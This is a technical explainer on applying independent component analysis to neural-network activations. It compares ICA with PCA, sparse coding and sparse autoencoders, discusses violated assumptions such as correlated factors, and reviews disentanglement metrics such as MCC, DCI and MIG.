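1. Choose a random direction w of length one.
2. Compute w⁺ = E[x̃ g(w·x̃)] − E[g′(w·x̃)] w, where g is the derivative of G. For log-cosh, g is the hyperbolic tangent.
3. Divide w⁺ by its length to get the new w.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the direction stops changing.

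The update approximates Newton's method, which normally requires inverting a matrix at every step. Because the data are white, FastICA can replace that matrix with a single number. It also has no learning rate to tune.

With kurtosis as the contrast, the update becomes w⁺ = E[x̃ (w·x̃)³] − 3w. Given unlimited data, this changes each factor weight qᵢ to kurt(sᵢ)qᵢ³. In the two-neuron layer with Laplace factors, starting along neuron 1 gives weights of 0.8 on sentiment and −0.6 on tense, so tense's weight is 0.75 times the size of sentiment's. Each step cubes this ratio, reducing it to 0.42, then 0.075, then 0.0004. The angle between w and the sentiment direction falls from 37 degrees to 23, then 4.3, then 0.02. Without the subtracted 3w, the first step would only reduce the ratio to 0.62.

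FastICA stops when the dot product of the old and new directions is almost 1 or −1, since w and −w describe the same component. When it fits many components together, it normally continues until the slowest one meets this condition. Liu and Han use a threshold of 10⁻⁴ for the change between steps. If the change is measured as one minus the absolute dot product, it is about 0.003 at the third step of the example and far below the threshold at the fourth.

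The algorithm must also avoid finding the same factor more than once. After whitening, the factor directions are perpendicular, so the algorithm can find components one at a time and subtract from each new w its projections onto the directions already found. Alternatively, it can update all the directions at once and then make them perpendicular by replacing the matrix W of directions with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W. This second method gives no component priority over the others.

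Convergence is fast once the search is near a factor, but in many dimensions a random start is nearly perpendicular to every factor. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, studied d-dimensional data in which only one direction is non-Gaussian. A random start has a weight of about 1/√d on that direction, and cubing shrinks this to a signal of about d^(−3/2). With n samples, the random error in the update is about √(d/n), so the signal matches the error only when n reaches about d⁴. Ricci and colleagues proved that FastICA needs about this many samples to recover the direction in one step. The best efficient methods need only about d².

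For 1,000 neurons, d⁴ is a trillion. This is a worst case in some respects, since the data contain only one non-Gaussian direction. FastICA made progress with 2d² samples on patches of natural images. Ricci and colleagues attribute this partly to how strongly non-Gaussian images are.

### Sign, order and scale

ICA recovers the factors only up to order and scale, so by convention every component has a variance of one. The sign is still arbitrary, so a sentiment component may have positive values for sentences with negative sentiment. Liu and Han therefore label the positive and negative sides of a component separately.

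The components also have no natural order, because whitening removes the differences in variance that PCA uses to rank its directions. Component 12 in one run may be component 400 in the next, with its sign reversed, so anyone comparing runs has to match the components first.

Each component also has two vectors in the original neuron space, one for reading its score and one for the pattern it adds to the activation. The two vectors differ when the factor directions aren't perpendicular. For example, if sentiment lies along (1, 0) and tense along (0.6, 0.8), sentiment adds only to neuron 1, but reading its score requires the weights (1, −0.75) to cancel tense's contribution to neuron 1.

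### What kurtosis reveals about sparse factors

Many plausible factors in a language model are absent most of the time. Consider a factor that is on with probability p and off otherwise. Its variance is p(1 − p), and after centring and scaling to variance one, its excess kurtosis is

(1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p))

| Probability of being on | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.21 | about 0 |
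| 0.5 | −2 |

A factor that is on 1% of the time is easy to distinguish from a broad mixture, because its excess kurtosis is about 95, while that of a direction mixing 100 such factors equally is about 0.95. But the kurtosis estimate depends almost entirely on the few inputs where the factor is on, which makes it easy to confuse a rare factor with a few outliers.

Near p = 0.21, a two-valued factor has zero kurtosis, so kurtosis can't distinguish it from a Gaussian even though the two distributions are very different. ICA can still find a single factor with zero kurtosis by elimination, as the direction perpendicular to all the others, but two or more such factors remain mixed together. Log-cosh has the same problem with two-valued factors near p = 0.23. Both measures fail because they treat positive and negative values alike and so ignore skewness. Ricci and colleagues built a skewed factor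 whose fourth-order term was zero, and FastICA failed to detect it. A contrast that includes an odd function, such as y³, could detect it.

At p = 0.5, the kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. This is the ±1 case from the original two-neuron layer. A search for large absolute kurtosis finds the factor easily, but a search for large positive kurtosis would miss it.

### Is ICA a sparse method?

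Hyvärinen and colleagues equate sparseness with positive excess kurtosis in their textbook, and ICA often finds components that are sparse in this sense. When they applied FastICA to 10,000 small patches of natural scenes, they found directions resembling short edges at various positions and angles, and the scores on these directions were strongly heavy-tailed.

Even so, researchers usually class ICA as a non-sparse method, because its scores are almost never exactly zero. After centring and scaling, a factor that is on 1% of the time has a score of 9.95 when on and −0.10 when off. Rebuilding an activation exactly therefore takes all the components, whereas an SAE uses only its active latents. ICA also doesn't favour sparse factors over flat ones. For instance, the average brightness of a natural image patch typically gives a component that isn't sparse, which the textbook removes before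 looking for sparse ones.

Sparse coding, the older method behind SAEs, has such a preference, because its loss also penalises the sizes of the scores. For heavy-tailed factors it finds much the same directions as ICA, but for flat factors it can fail completely. In the original ±1 layer, the 45-degree mixtures are (sentiment + tense)/√2 and (tense − sentiment)/√2. For every input, one mixture is zero and the other is 1.41 or −1.41, so their absolute values add up to 1.41, while those of the true factors add up to 2. Both pairs allow perfect reconstruction, so a penalty on absolute values favours the mixtures, even though each mixes both factors equally. FastICA would find the true factors, because their kurtosis is furthest from zero.

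Le and colleagues made the connection between ICA and sparse coding precise. They start from the version of ICA that minimises log-cosh:

minimise Σⱼ log cosh(wⱼ·x), subject to WWᵀ = I

The constraint keeps the directions perpendicular and of length one. Without it, the best solution would be to set them all to zero. But it also rules out an overcomplete set of directions. Reconstruction ICA replaces the constraint with a penalty:

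minimise λ‖WᵀWx − x‖² + Σⱼ log cosh(wⱼ·x)

Both expressions are averaged over the data. When the data are white, the average reconstruction error equals the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, so it measures how far W is from satisfying the constraint, up to a constant that depends only on the number of directions. As λ grows without limit, the method becomes ordinary ICA, provided there are no more components than neurons. At finite λ, it can learn an overcomplete set. It also depends less on whitening. On raw image patches, ordinary ICA learned very noisy directions, while reconstruction ICA still found structure.

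The second formula is also the loss of a simple autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share the weights W, with no offsets and no nonlinear step. The SAEs used on language models add a ReLU step and usually a separate decoder. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs as ICA with an added noise model, trained by gradient descent. That is a fair description of what the methods have in common, but it leaves out the preference for sparse factors. Liu and Han found that the directions of public SAEs have higher kurtosis than random directions, although SAE training doesn't directly reward kurtosis.

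### PCA and non-negative matrix factorization

PCA fits into the same framework because, as Ricci and colleagues note, it maximises the average of G(y) = y², which is the variance. PCA recovers the factors by itself only if their directions are perpendicular and their variances differ. If sentiment in the two-neuron layer varied twice as much as tense, PCA would find both.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) solves x ≈ As with no negative entries in A or s. Directions can then only add and never cancel, which often yields recognisable parts of an object. NMF doesn't optimize for independence, and several different factorizations may fit the data equally well. It also needs non-negative data, so it can be applied to the output of a ReLU layer but not to the two-neuron layer or the residual stream, whose entries can be negative.

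| Method | What it optimises | Condition | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Variance along each direction | Perpendicular directions | No preferred axes when variances are equal |
| ICA | Non-Gaussianity of each score | Uncorrelated scores | No more components than neurons; Gaussian factors stay mixed |
| NMF | Reconstruction | No negative entries in directions or scores | Needs non-negative data; solution often not unique |
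| Sparse coding | Reconstruction and small scores | Limited length of directions | Can prefer sparse mixtures to the true factors |

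## What does ICA assume, and do network activations fit?

ICA returns components even when the data don't meet its assumptions. Comon's guarantee requires noiseless linear mixing, independent factors of which at most one is Gaussian, and an invertible mixing matrix, which rules out having more factors than dimensions. Network activations seem to meet some of these conditions and clearly break others.

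### Linear mixing and noise

Word embeddings give some support for linear mixing, because a sum of a few directions captures much of a word's meaning. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) ran FastICA on 300-dimensional embeddings and labelled each component by its highest-scoring word. The embedding of "ferrari" scores high on a component for cars and on one for Italian words, and "kurosawa" scores high on components for film and Japanese. When the paper kept only each word's largest scores and set the rest to zero, the embeddings did better on analogy and word-similarity tests with ICA components than with PCA ones.

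Some tokens in language models have activations far longer than the rest, and Liu and Han found that FastICA often converged slowly or not at all on raw activations. They therefore divide each activation by its length before fitting. With a million activations from GPT-2 Small, FastICA met its usual stopping rule on 2 of 12 layers without this step and on 8 with it. Accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged raised the number to 10. But the division isn't linear, so if x = As held exactly before it, x = As holds only approximately afterwards. For example, if a factor adds a vector of length 1, its contribution after the division is still 1 when it is active alone, but 0.71 when a perpendicular factor of the same strength is also active.

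Activations contain no measurement noise, because a network computes them exactly, but any part of an activation that the factors don't explain has the same effect. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* lists sensitivity to noise among ICA's practical problems. Whitening is one reason for this sensitivity. If sentiment lies along (1, 0) and tense along (0.6, 0.8), whitening makes the two directions perpendicular when there is no noise. When each neuron also has independent noise with a variance of 0.4, whitening leaves them 77 degrees apart, so no rotation of perpendicular axes can line up with both.

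### Non-Gaussian factors

The assumption of non-Gaussianity has better support. Public SAE directions have higher excess kurtosis than random ones, and Liu and Han found that ICA directions have higher kurtosis still in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Random directions were close to Gaussian, which is consistent with the assumption because a random direction mixes many factors.

ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so it would find a few that appear non-Gaussian even in Gaussian data. After whitening, an activation in d dimensions has a length of about √d. A direction pointing at one activation gives it a score of about √d, which adds about d²/n to the average fourth power over n activations. With a million activations, this chance effect produces an excess kurtosis of about 0.6 in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, and 5.3 in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304. Liu and Han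 illustrate their labels with four components whose excess kurtosis ranges from 23 to 298, which is too high for this effect to explain.

Yamagiwa and colleagues used a different check, fitting ICA separately to the embeddings of English and five other languages. They matched the components using known translations, then looked up each English word's nearest neighbour in the other language. This found the right translation 43% of the time on one collection of embeddings and 19% on another, compared with 2% and 1% for PCA. A linear map trained on translation pairs reached 79% and 85%, so the match between ICA components is far from complete. Still, components that recur across languages are unlikely to be sampling accidents.

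None of this shows that at most one factor is Gaussian, since there could be several near-Gaussian factors among hundreds of heavy-tailed ones. ICA would have no basis for choosing directions among the near-Gaussian factors, which may be one reason why some components never stabilize.

### The cost of correlated factors

The independence assumption is harder to defend. Many factors in text occur together, and whitening forces ICA's components to be uncorrelated, so ICA cannot recover two correlated factors exactly.

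A little geometry gives the size of the loss. Draw each factor as an arrow of length one, so that the correlation between two factors is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Factors with a correlation of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart. ICA's components are 90 degrees apart, which leaves 30 degrees of mismatch to share between them. The average correlation is highest when each component takes half, and the cosine of 15 degrees is 0.97. For factors at an angle φ, each component misses by (90° − φ)/2. Since cos φ = r, the best average correlation is

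(√(1 + r) + √(1 − r))/2

The same drawing gives each component's correlation with the wrong factor, which is (√(1 + r) − √(1 − r))/2.

| Correlation between factors | Best average correlation | Correlation with the wrong factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The values in the middle column look good even where those in the right-hand column don't, which matters for any metric based on correlations. Results are also worse for larger groups of factors than for pairs. If every pair among 100 factors has a correlation of 0.5, the best average is only 0.77.

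These figures are upper limits. ICA may fall below them because it chooses the least Gaussian rotation, which may not be the one closest to the factors. PCA has the same limits because its scores are also uncorrelated. The correlation between factors depends on the text as well as the network, so researchers could raise the limits by fitting ICA to text in which the factors are balanced, but they would have to know the factors first.

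### Hierarchy and mutual exclusion

Some dependence comes from what concepts mean, and no choice of natural text will remove it. Every dog is an animal. If a parent concept is present with probability p and its child with probability q, their correlation is

√(q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)))

If 10% of tokens are about animals and 2% are about dogs, the correlation between the two topics is 0.43. If half of the animal tokens are about dogs, it is 0.69.

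Mutual exclusion often creates a milder dependence. Two concepts that never occur together, each present 1% of the time, have a correlation of only −0.01. The dependence is stronger when the alternatives are common and one of them is always present. Suppose every text is in English, Korean or Arabic, with equal probability. Any two of these factors have a correlation of −0.5, and any two determine the third. The activations form the three corners of a triangle in a plane, so ICA can return only two components for three languages. After whitening, the triangle has equal sides, and its excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction, so a search based on kurtosis cannot distinguish one pair of components from another. Skewness would help, since it is greatest along the directions that point at the corners.

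### The dependence that remains in word embeddings

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured how far ICA components of word embeddings are from independent. For two components with scores Sᵢ and Sⱼ, they computed

E[Sᵢ² Sⱼ²]

This average is 1 if the components are independent, because each score has a variance of 1. It is higher if the same words have large scores on both components.

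| Components, by top word | E[Sᵢ² Sⱼ²] |
|---|---|
| "dna" and "acid" | 2.32 |
| "blood" and "disorder" | 2.12 |
| "greek" and "goddess" | 2.00 |
| "dishes" and "beer" | 1.93 |
| "dishes" and "statesman" | 0.99 |

All these pairs are uncorrelated. "Ribose" and "deoxyribose" score high on both the "dna" and the "acid" component, but on other words the product of the two scores is negative, which cancels their effect on the correlation. Squared scores can't cancel this way because they are never negative.

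More dependent components tend to be closer in meaning. Oyama and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o mini which of two word lists was closer to a component's own top words. It chose the list from the most dependent component 69% of the time and the list from a weakly dependent one 27% of the time. The first four pairs in the table are extreme cases among the 44,850 possible pairs of 300 components, and the embeddings give each word a single vector regardless of context. The study therefore shows that dependence remains after ICA in a simple case, but not how much remains in a language model's activations.

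The components were still meaningful even though the data violated the assumption. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how clearly an unrelated word stood out from a component's top five words. ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.13 for PCA and 1.26 for varimax, an older method of rotating components.

### Independence or sparsity?

If the factors are dependent, ICA's success needs another explanation. One possible explanation, disputed in brain imaging, is sparsity. *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that practical algorithms measure non-Gaussianity because it is simpler to compute than dependence. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that two such algorithms, FastICA and Infomax, work on brain scans because they pick out sparse components.

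Their simulations used pairs of brain maps, each with an active rectangle on a quieter background. The team mixed the two maps and tested whether the algorithms could separate them. Sliding one rectangle changed the dependence between the maps. The maps are independent when the second rectangle covers the same share of the first as it does of the whole map. When the rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the map, both algorithms failed on independent maps but succeeded when the rectangles didn't touch, even though the maps were then dependent. When the rectangles covered 4% and 5%, both algorithms succeeded however much the rectangles overlapped.

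The team also scanned three people who watched two flashing checkerboard wedges. The results changed little whether or not the wedges' positions made the brain patterns independent. Recovery usually improved when the analysis covered more of the brain, so that a smaller share of the analyzed area was active.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*. They pointed out that the maps in the failed cases had almost zero excess kurtosis, so algorithms that rely on heavy tails had no signal to use. They then drew independent factors with the same distributions as the original maps, and added a case in which the active region fills most of the map. In the table, an error of 0 is perfect and anything below 0.1 is good. The last column shows a more flexible ICA algorithm, which adapts to both flat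 and heavy-tailed distributions.

| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two factors | FastICA error | Flexible ICA error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (4% and 5%) | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium (15% and 20%) | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large (48% and 50%) | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

FastICA did best on the very large regions, which are the least sparse by Daubechies and colleagues' first definition. The medium case has an excess kurtosis of about zero, like the on-off factor that is on 21% of the time.

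Calhoun and colleagues are right that FastICA failed on the simulated independent maps because of the maps' distributions. But part of the disagreement is about which value counts as zero. When the active region fills most of the map, background values are rare and most scores lie close to the mean. Calhoun and colleagues themselves show that how sparse such a map is depends on where one places the origin. They also accept that ICA can separate some dependent factors, and they didn't repeat the checkerboard experiment.

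In practice, standard FastICA finds heavy-tailed directions in network activations. When those directions are interpretable, this is evidence that interpretable factors are heavy-tailed, but it is little evidence about whether they are independent.

### Absorption and hedging in sparse autoencoders

SAEs don't require uncorrelated latents, so the ceiling on correlation does not apply to them. Dependent factors cause them different problems.

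Suppose "animal" adds a direction a to the activation and "dog" adds a direction b, where a and b are perpendicular and have length one. Text about horses gives a, and text about dogs gives a + b. An SAE with a separate latent for each factor activates both on dog text, for a sparsity penalty of 2. If the second latent instead points along (a + b)/√2, it can reconstruct the dog activation by itself, with an activation and penalty of 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct perfectly, so training favours the second for its lower penalty. The encoder can easily produce this solution, because projecting onto a − b to compute the first latent gives 1 for horses and 0 for dogs.

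The first latent now looks like an animal latent but never activates on dogs. This is feature absorption, which is also why the latent for words starting with S doesn't activate on "short". *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in public SAEs, using the first letters of words as known concepts, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a fault that appears when an SAE has too few latents. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for the same two factors and no sparsity penalty, and one in five animal texts is about dogs. A latent pointing along a reconstructs horse texts perfectly but misses b in every dog text, for an average squared error of 0.20. Tilting the latent 13 degrees towards b reduces the average to 0.15, because the error falls more on dog texts than it rises on horse texts. If half the texts are about dogs, the best tilt is 32 degrees.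 The latent that should represent animals therefore also partly represents dogs, to a degree that depends on how common dogs are in the training text.

In the study's toy models, SAEs with a latent for every factor learned the true directions even though the factors were correlated. Adding latents to an SAE trained on a language model should therefore reduce hedging, but it also tends to increase absorption, so no single width is obviously right.

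### Methods that do not assume independence

Some newer methods replace independence with a different assumption. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder on differences between the activations of paired texts. One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three concepts change, and subtracting one activation from the other cancels everything else. If x = As, the difference between the activations is A times the difference between the factors. The autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences, with a limit on the average number of concepts that change.

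The method requires sufficiently varied pairs instead of independence. For every concept, the data must include pairs in which that concept stays fixed, and every other concept must change in at least one of these pairs. Concepts may be strongly correlated as long as they don't always change together. For example, "dog" and "animal" are allowed because going from a dog to a cat changes only "dog", and going from a horse to a table changes only "animal".

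Joshi and colleagues prove that the correct solution is then unique up to order and scale, but the proof also requires the sizes of the changes to vary continuously. In the two-neuron layer, sentiment and tense take only the values +1 and −1. If only sentiment changes between two texts, the true coordinates show one change and the 45-degree mixtures show two. If both factors flip, the true coordinates show two changes and the mixtures only one, because one of the mixtures stays exactly the same. The limit on changes therefore favours the mixtures if most pairs change both factors. With continuous changes, such exact cancellation has probability zero. Many plausible concepts are either present or absent, so the continuity condition may be harder to meet than the one about varied pairs.

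The theory also sets the limit equal to the true average number of changes, which nobody knows in practice. The number of changing concepts can't exceed the number of dimensions. This is a weaker restriction than ICA's, because concepts that stay fixed within every pair don't count.

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from how language models learn. It treats a concept, such as tense, as a discrete variable and considers the probability of each of its values given the text so far. It proves that the activation a model uses to predict the next token is approximately a linear mixture of the logarithms of these probabilities. The theorem allows concepts to depend on one another in any way, but it assumes that the text almost determines the value of every concept, that the model's output vectors for different tokens are sufficiently varied, and that changing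 the next token only slightly changes the probabilities of the concepts.

An ordinary sparsity penalty on the logarithms would treat a concept value that is present as inactive, because its logarithm is close to zero. A value with a probability of 0.99 has a logarithm of −0.01, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a logarithm of −4.6. Liu and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder whose latents represent the logarithms and apply the penalty to their exponentials.

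The theorem supports linear mixing, at least in the last layer, but it doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder will undo the mixture. The method relies on its sparsity penalty to do that. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when there are more concept values than dimensions, several sparse solutions may fit equally well, and some may capture only noise.

### Overcomplete ICA

Overcomplete ICA methods, such as reconstruction ICA, keep the independence assumption and drop the limit on the number of factors. This fits the superposition hypothesis, but it makes the directions and the scores harder to recover.

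The pentagon, with five factors in two dimensions, shows why directions can be hard to find. Suppose the factors are independent and have the same distribution. Excess kurtosis adds up over independent factors, and for five evenly spaced directions the total is 0.3 times the kurtosis of a single factor in every direction. Skewness is zero in every direction. The fifth power is the lowest whose average varies with direction, and only if the factors' distributions are lopsided enough. Averages of such high powers depend on a few extreme values, so estimating them takes a lot of data. If the factors are rarely active, a scatter plot would show five clear spokes, but a method has to use sparsity to find them.

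To recover the scores, overcomplete ICA has to prefer sparse combinations of factors, as an SAE does. How far this works depends on how closely the directions crowd together. Let μ be the largest cosine between any two directions, ignoring its sign. By a standard result in sparse coding, a combination of k directions is certain to be the sparsest explanation of an activation if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

In the pentagon, μ is 0.81, so the guarantee covers only one active factor at a time. With 65,536 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, μ is at least 0.02 however the directions are arranged, so the guarantee covers at most 24 active factors. The guarantee is a worst-case bound, and sparse combinations are often unique well beyond it.

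Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, fine-tuned an SAE of this size on Gemma 2 2B, with 20 latents active at a time. Its directions overlapped most when training included no penalty for overlap, and they overlapped less as the team increased the penalty. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems did not fall. But the team also fine-tuned the language model around the SAE. The experiment therefore shows that a model can work with nearly perpendicular directions, but the original model's directions may overlap more.

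## How is disentanglement scored when the true factors are known?

To score a decomposition against the true factors, researchers need data for which they know every factor's value, so they usually generate it. In the simplest tests, they draw factor values from a chosen distribution and pass them through a known mixing function. In tests with images, they choose the factor values and then render or photograph the matching scene.

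| Data set | Images | Recorded factors (number of values) |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 2D shapes | Shape (3), size (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) |
| Shapes3D | Rendered objects in a room | Floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object size, object type, angle |
| Cars3D | Rendered cars | Camera elevation (4), viewing direction (24), car type (183) |
| MPI3D-Real | Photographs of a robot arm holding an object | Object colour (6), shape (6) and size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm rotations (40 each) |

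dSprites has exactly one image for each combination of values, or 737,280 in all, so its factors are independent, unlike many factors in text.

All the scores below start from n examples, each with the values of d factors, s₁ to s_d, and m coordinates, y₁ to y_m.

### Correlation and regression

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different coordinate and averages the correlations:

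MCC = (1/d) max_π Σⱼ |corr(sⱼ, y_π(j))|

Here π is a pairing, and the maximum is over all pairings. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on nonlinear ICA, finds the best pairing with a standard algorithm for assignment problems. In the two-neuron layer, sentiment has a correlation of 0.8 with neuron 1 and 0.6 with neuron 2, while tense has correlations of −0.6 and 0.8. Pairing sentiment with neuron 1 and tense with neuron 2 gives an MCC of 0.8.

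That is a high score for two neurons that each respond to both factors. Even if each neuron mixed the factors equally, the MCC would be 0.71, so an MCC well above zero doesn't mean that a method has separated the factors.

With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, MCC tests whether the factors are recovered up to order and scale. If a factor s is Gaussian and a coordinate holds s³ instead of s, the correlation is only 0.77. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values, so it is 1 in this case. With Spearman correlation, MCC therefore also counts a factor as recovered when the coordinate holds an increasing or decreasing function of it, which can differ for each factor.

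Linear R² predicts each factor from a weighted sum of all the coordinates:

R²ⱼ = 1 − E[(sⱼ − ŝⱼ)²] / Var(sⱼ)

Here ŝⱼ is the prediction, and the final score is the average over factors. The raw neurons score 1, because weighted sums of them give both factors exactly. R² therefore tests recovery only up to an invertible linear mix. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) accordingly uses MCC for single factors and R² for the space that a group of factors spans.

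R² can't be used to rank ICA against PCA when both keep all their components, because both are invertible linear maps of the centred activations. They have the same R² as the raw neurons or a random rotation of them.

### DCI

Eastwood and Williams proposed the DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) in 2018. They trained a probe to predict each factor from all the coordinates, then measured how important each coordinate was to the prediction. With a linear probe, importance can be the size of a coordinate's weight. With decision trees, it is how much the splits on that coordinate improve the prediction.

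Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of coordinate i for factor j, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to one. Dividing a coordinate's importances by their total gives its shares, Pᵢⱼ. Its disentanglement is one minus the entropy of those shares:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_d Pᵢⱼ

Suppose there are two factors and a coordinate has importances of 0.9 and 0.1 for them. The entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47, so the coordinate's disentanglement is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. A coordinate used for only one factor scores 1, and one used equally for both scores 0. The overall score, D, is the average of the coordinates' scores, weighted by each coordinate's share of the total importance, so unused coordinates don't affect it.

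The base of the logarithm is the number of factors, which makes scores from different data sets hard to compare. With ten factors instead of two, a coordinate with the same 0.9 and 0.1 split scores 0.86.

Completeness applies the same idea to each factor:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_m Rᵢⱼ

Suppose two coordinates reflect only tense, with equal importance, and a third reflects only sentiment. Each coordinate reflects one factor, so D is 1. But tense has a completeness of 1 − log₃ 2 = 0.37, and the average over the two factors is 0.68. Splitting a factor across coordinates therefore lowers completeness but not D. Barin Pacela and colleagues relied on D for this reason when they fitted ten coordinates to the six factors of Shapes3D.

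Informativeness, I, is one minus the prediction error. It depends on the probe, because a more flexible probe can predict the factors more accurately from the same coordinates.

### Explicitness and size

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, added two scores. Size is S = d/m, the number of factors divided by the number of coordinates. Explicitness, E, measures how simple a probe can be and still do well. The team trained probes of increasing capacity and plotted the loss of each one. If A is the area between this curve and its lowest point, then

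E = 1 − A / (½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best))

where κ is the probe's capacity, ℓ_base is the loss from guessing and ℓ_best is the lowest possible loss. E is 1 if the simplest probe already reaches the lowest loss, and 0 if the loss falls in a straight line to the best possible value as capacity grows.

The scores correspond to degrees of identifiability only if the representation has as many coordinates as there are factors, the simplest probe is linear, and the importance measure gives a coordinate zero only when the probe ignores it.

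| Scores equal to 1 | Factors recovered up to |
|---|---|
| D, C, I and E | Order and sign, after scaling to variance one |
| D, C and I | Order and a separate invertible function of each factor |
| I and E | An invertible linear mix |

Eastwood and colleagues computed the scores on MPI3D-Real for several representations. The table shows the results with neural-network probes, along with D computed with a random forest, a collection of decision trees.

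| Representation | D | C | I | E | D, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors plus noise | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| True factors, linearly mixed | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| Standard VAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| VAE with a disentanglement penalty | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The mixed factors are perfectly informative and explicit, but their D is close to zero. The last row is more worrying because raw pixels got a higher D than either VAE with a random forest, though nobody would call pixels disentangled. This is probably because there are thousands of pixels, so the forest can use different ones for each factor. A DCI score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the probe and the number of coordinates.

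Across 30 representations, explicitness (E) correlated strongly with performance on new tasks, at 0.96 for linear probes and 0.88 for shallow forests. D and C correlated much more weakly with linear-probe performance. But E also rises with the size of the representation, from 0.72 for an autoencoder with 10 coordinates to 0.93 for one with 500. Barin Pacela and colleagues left E out because it takes a lot of computation.

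### The mutual information gap

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced a score that needs no probe. The mutual information I(y; s) is the amount by which knowing a coordinate reduces uncertainty about a factor. The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two most informative coordinates for each factor:

MIG = (1/d) Σⱼ [I(y₍₁₎; sⱼ) − I(y₍₂₎; sⱼ)] / H(sⱼ)

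Here y₍₁₎ and y₍₂₎ are the most and second most informative coordinates for factor j, and H(sⱼ) is the factor's entropy. The gap is 1 if one coordinate determines the factor and no other coordinate carries any information about it.

In the two-neuron layer, neuron 1 takes a different value for each of the four combinations of sentiment and tense, so it determines both factors. Neuron 2 also determines both, so each gap is zero. The table compares all the scores on this layer, with DCI computed using a linear probe.

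| Score | Raw neurons | After the 37-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.8 | 1 |
| Linear R² | 1 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.01 | 1 |
| DCI completeness | 0.01 | 1 |
| MIG | 0 | 1 |

Every score is 1 for the correct answer, but the scores for the raw neurons range from 0 to 1. The scores also penalise different faults. MIG and completeness both fall when a factor is spread over several coordinates, but MIG doesn't fall when one coordinate captures several factors.

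This affects real comparisons. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), which extends Locatello and colleagues' VAE experiment, includes two Shapes3D models that looked about equally disentangled when the team varied one coordinate at a time and inspected the images. One model had a higher MIG than the other (0.66 versus 0.33) but a lower D (0.77 versus 0.94).

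The same formula often ranked the same models differently depending on whether the team estimated the link between coordinates and factors with tree importances, mutual information or linear classifiers. They recommend the DCI formula with tree importances or mutual information, and ideally both. To estimate mutual information, they sorted each coordinate into 20 bins. Repeated runs gave similar rankings with the usual 10,000 examples, but rankings were much less stable with 100.

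### Testing the scores themselves

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on representations whose quality they already knew. They also found 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, of which 25 used MCC, nine used R², two used DCI and none used MIG. Work on image models still uses DCI and MIG, as in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026).

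The team drew factor values and computed the coordinates with nine fixed rules instead of training encoders, so no failure could come from bad training. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 examples.

| Constructed encoder | Example coordinates | Are the factors separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled factors | 2s₁, −s₂ | Yes |
| Reshaped factors | tanh s₁, s₂³ | Yes |
| Linear mixture | As many weighted sums as factors | No |
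| Dropped factors | s₁ only | Yes, but some are missing |
| Duplicates | 1.3s₁, −0.7s₂, 0.9s₁, −1.5s₂ | Yes, with copies |
| Reshaped factors with extras | tanh s₁, s₂³, s₁s₂ | Yes, apart from the extras |
| Overcomplete mixture | More weighted sums than factors | No |
| Distributed code | sin s₁, cos s₁, sin s₂, cos s₂ | Yes, in groups |
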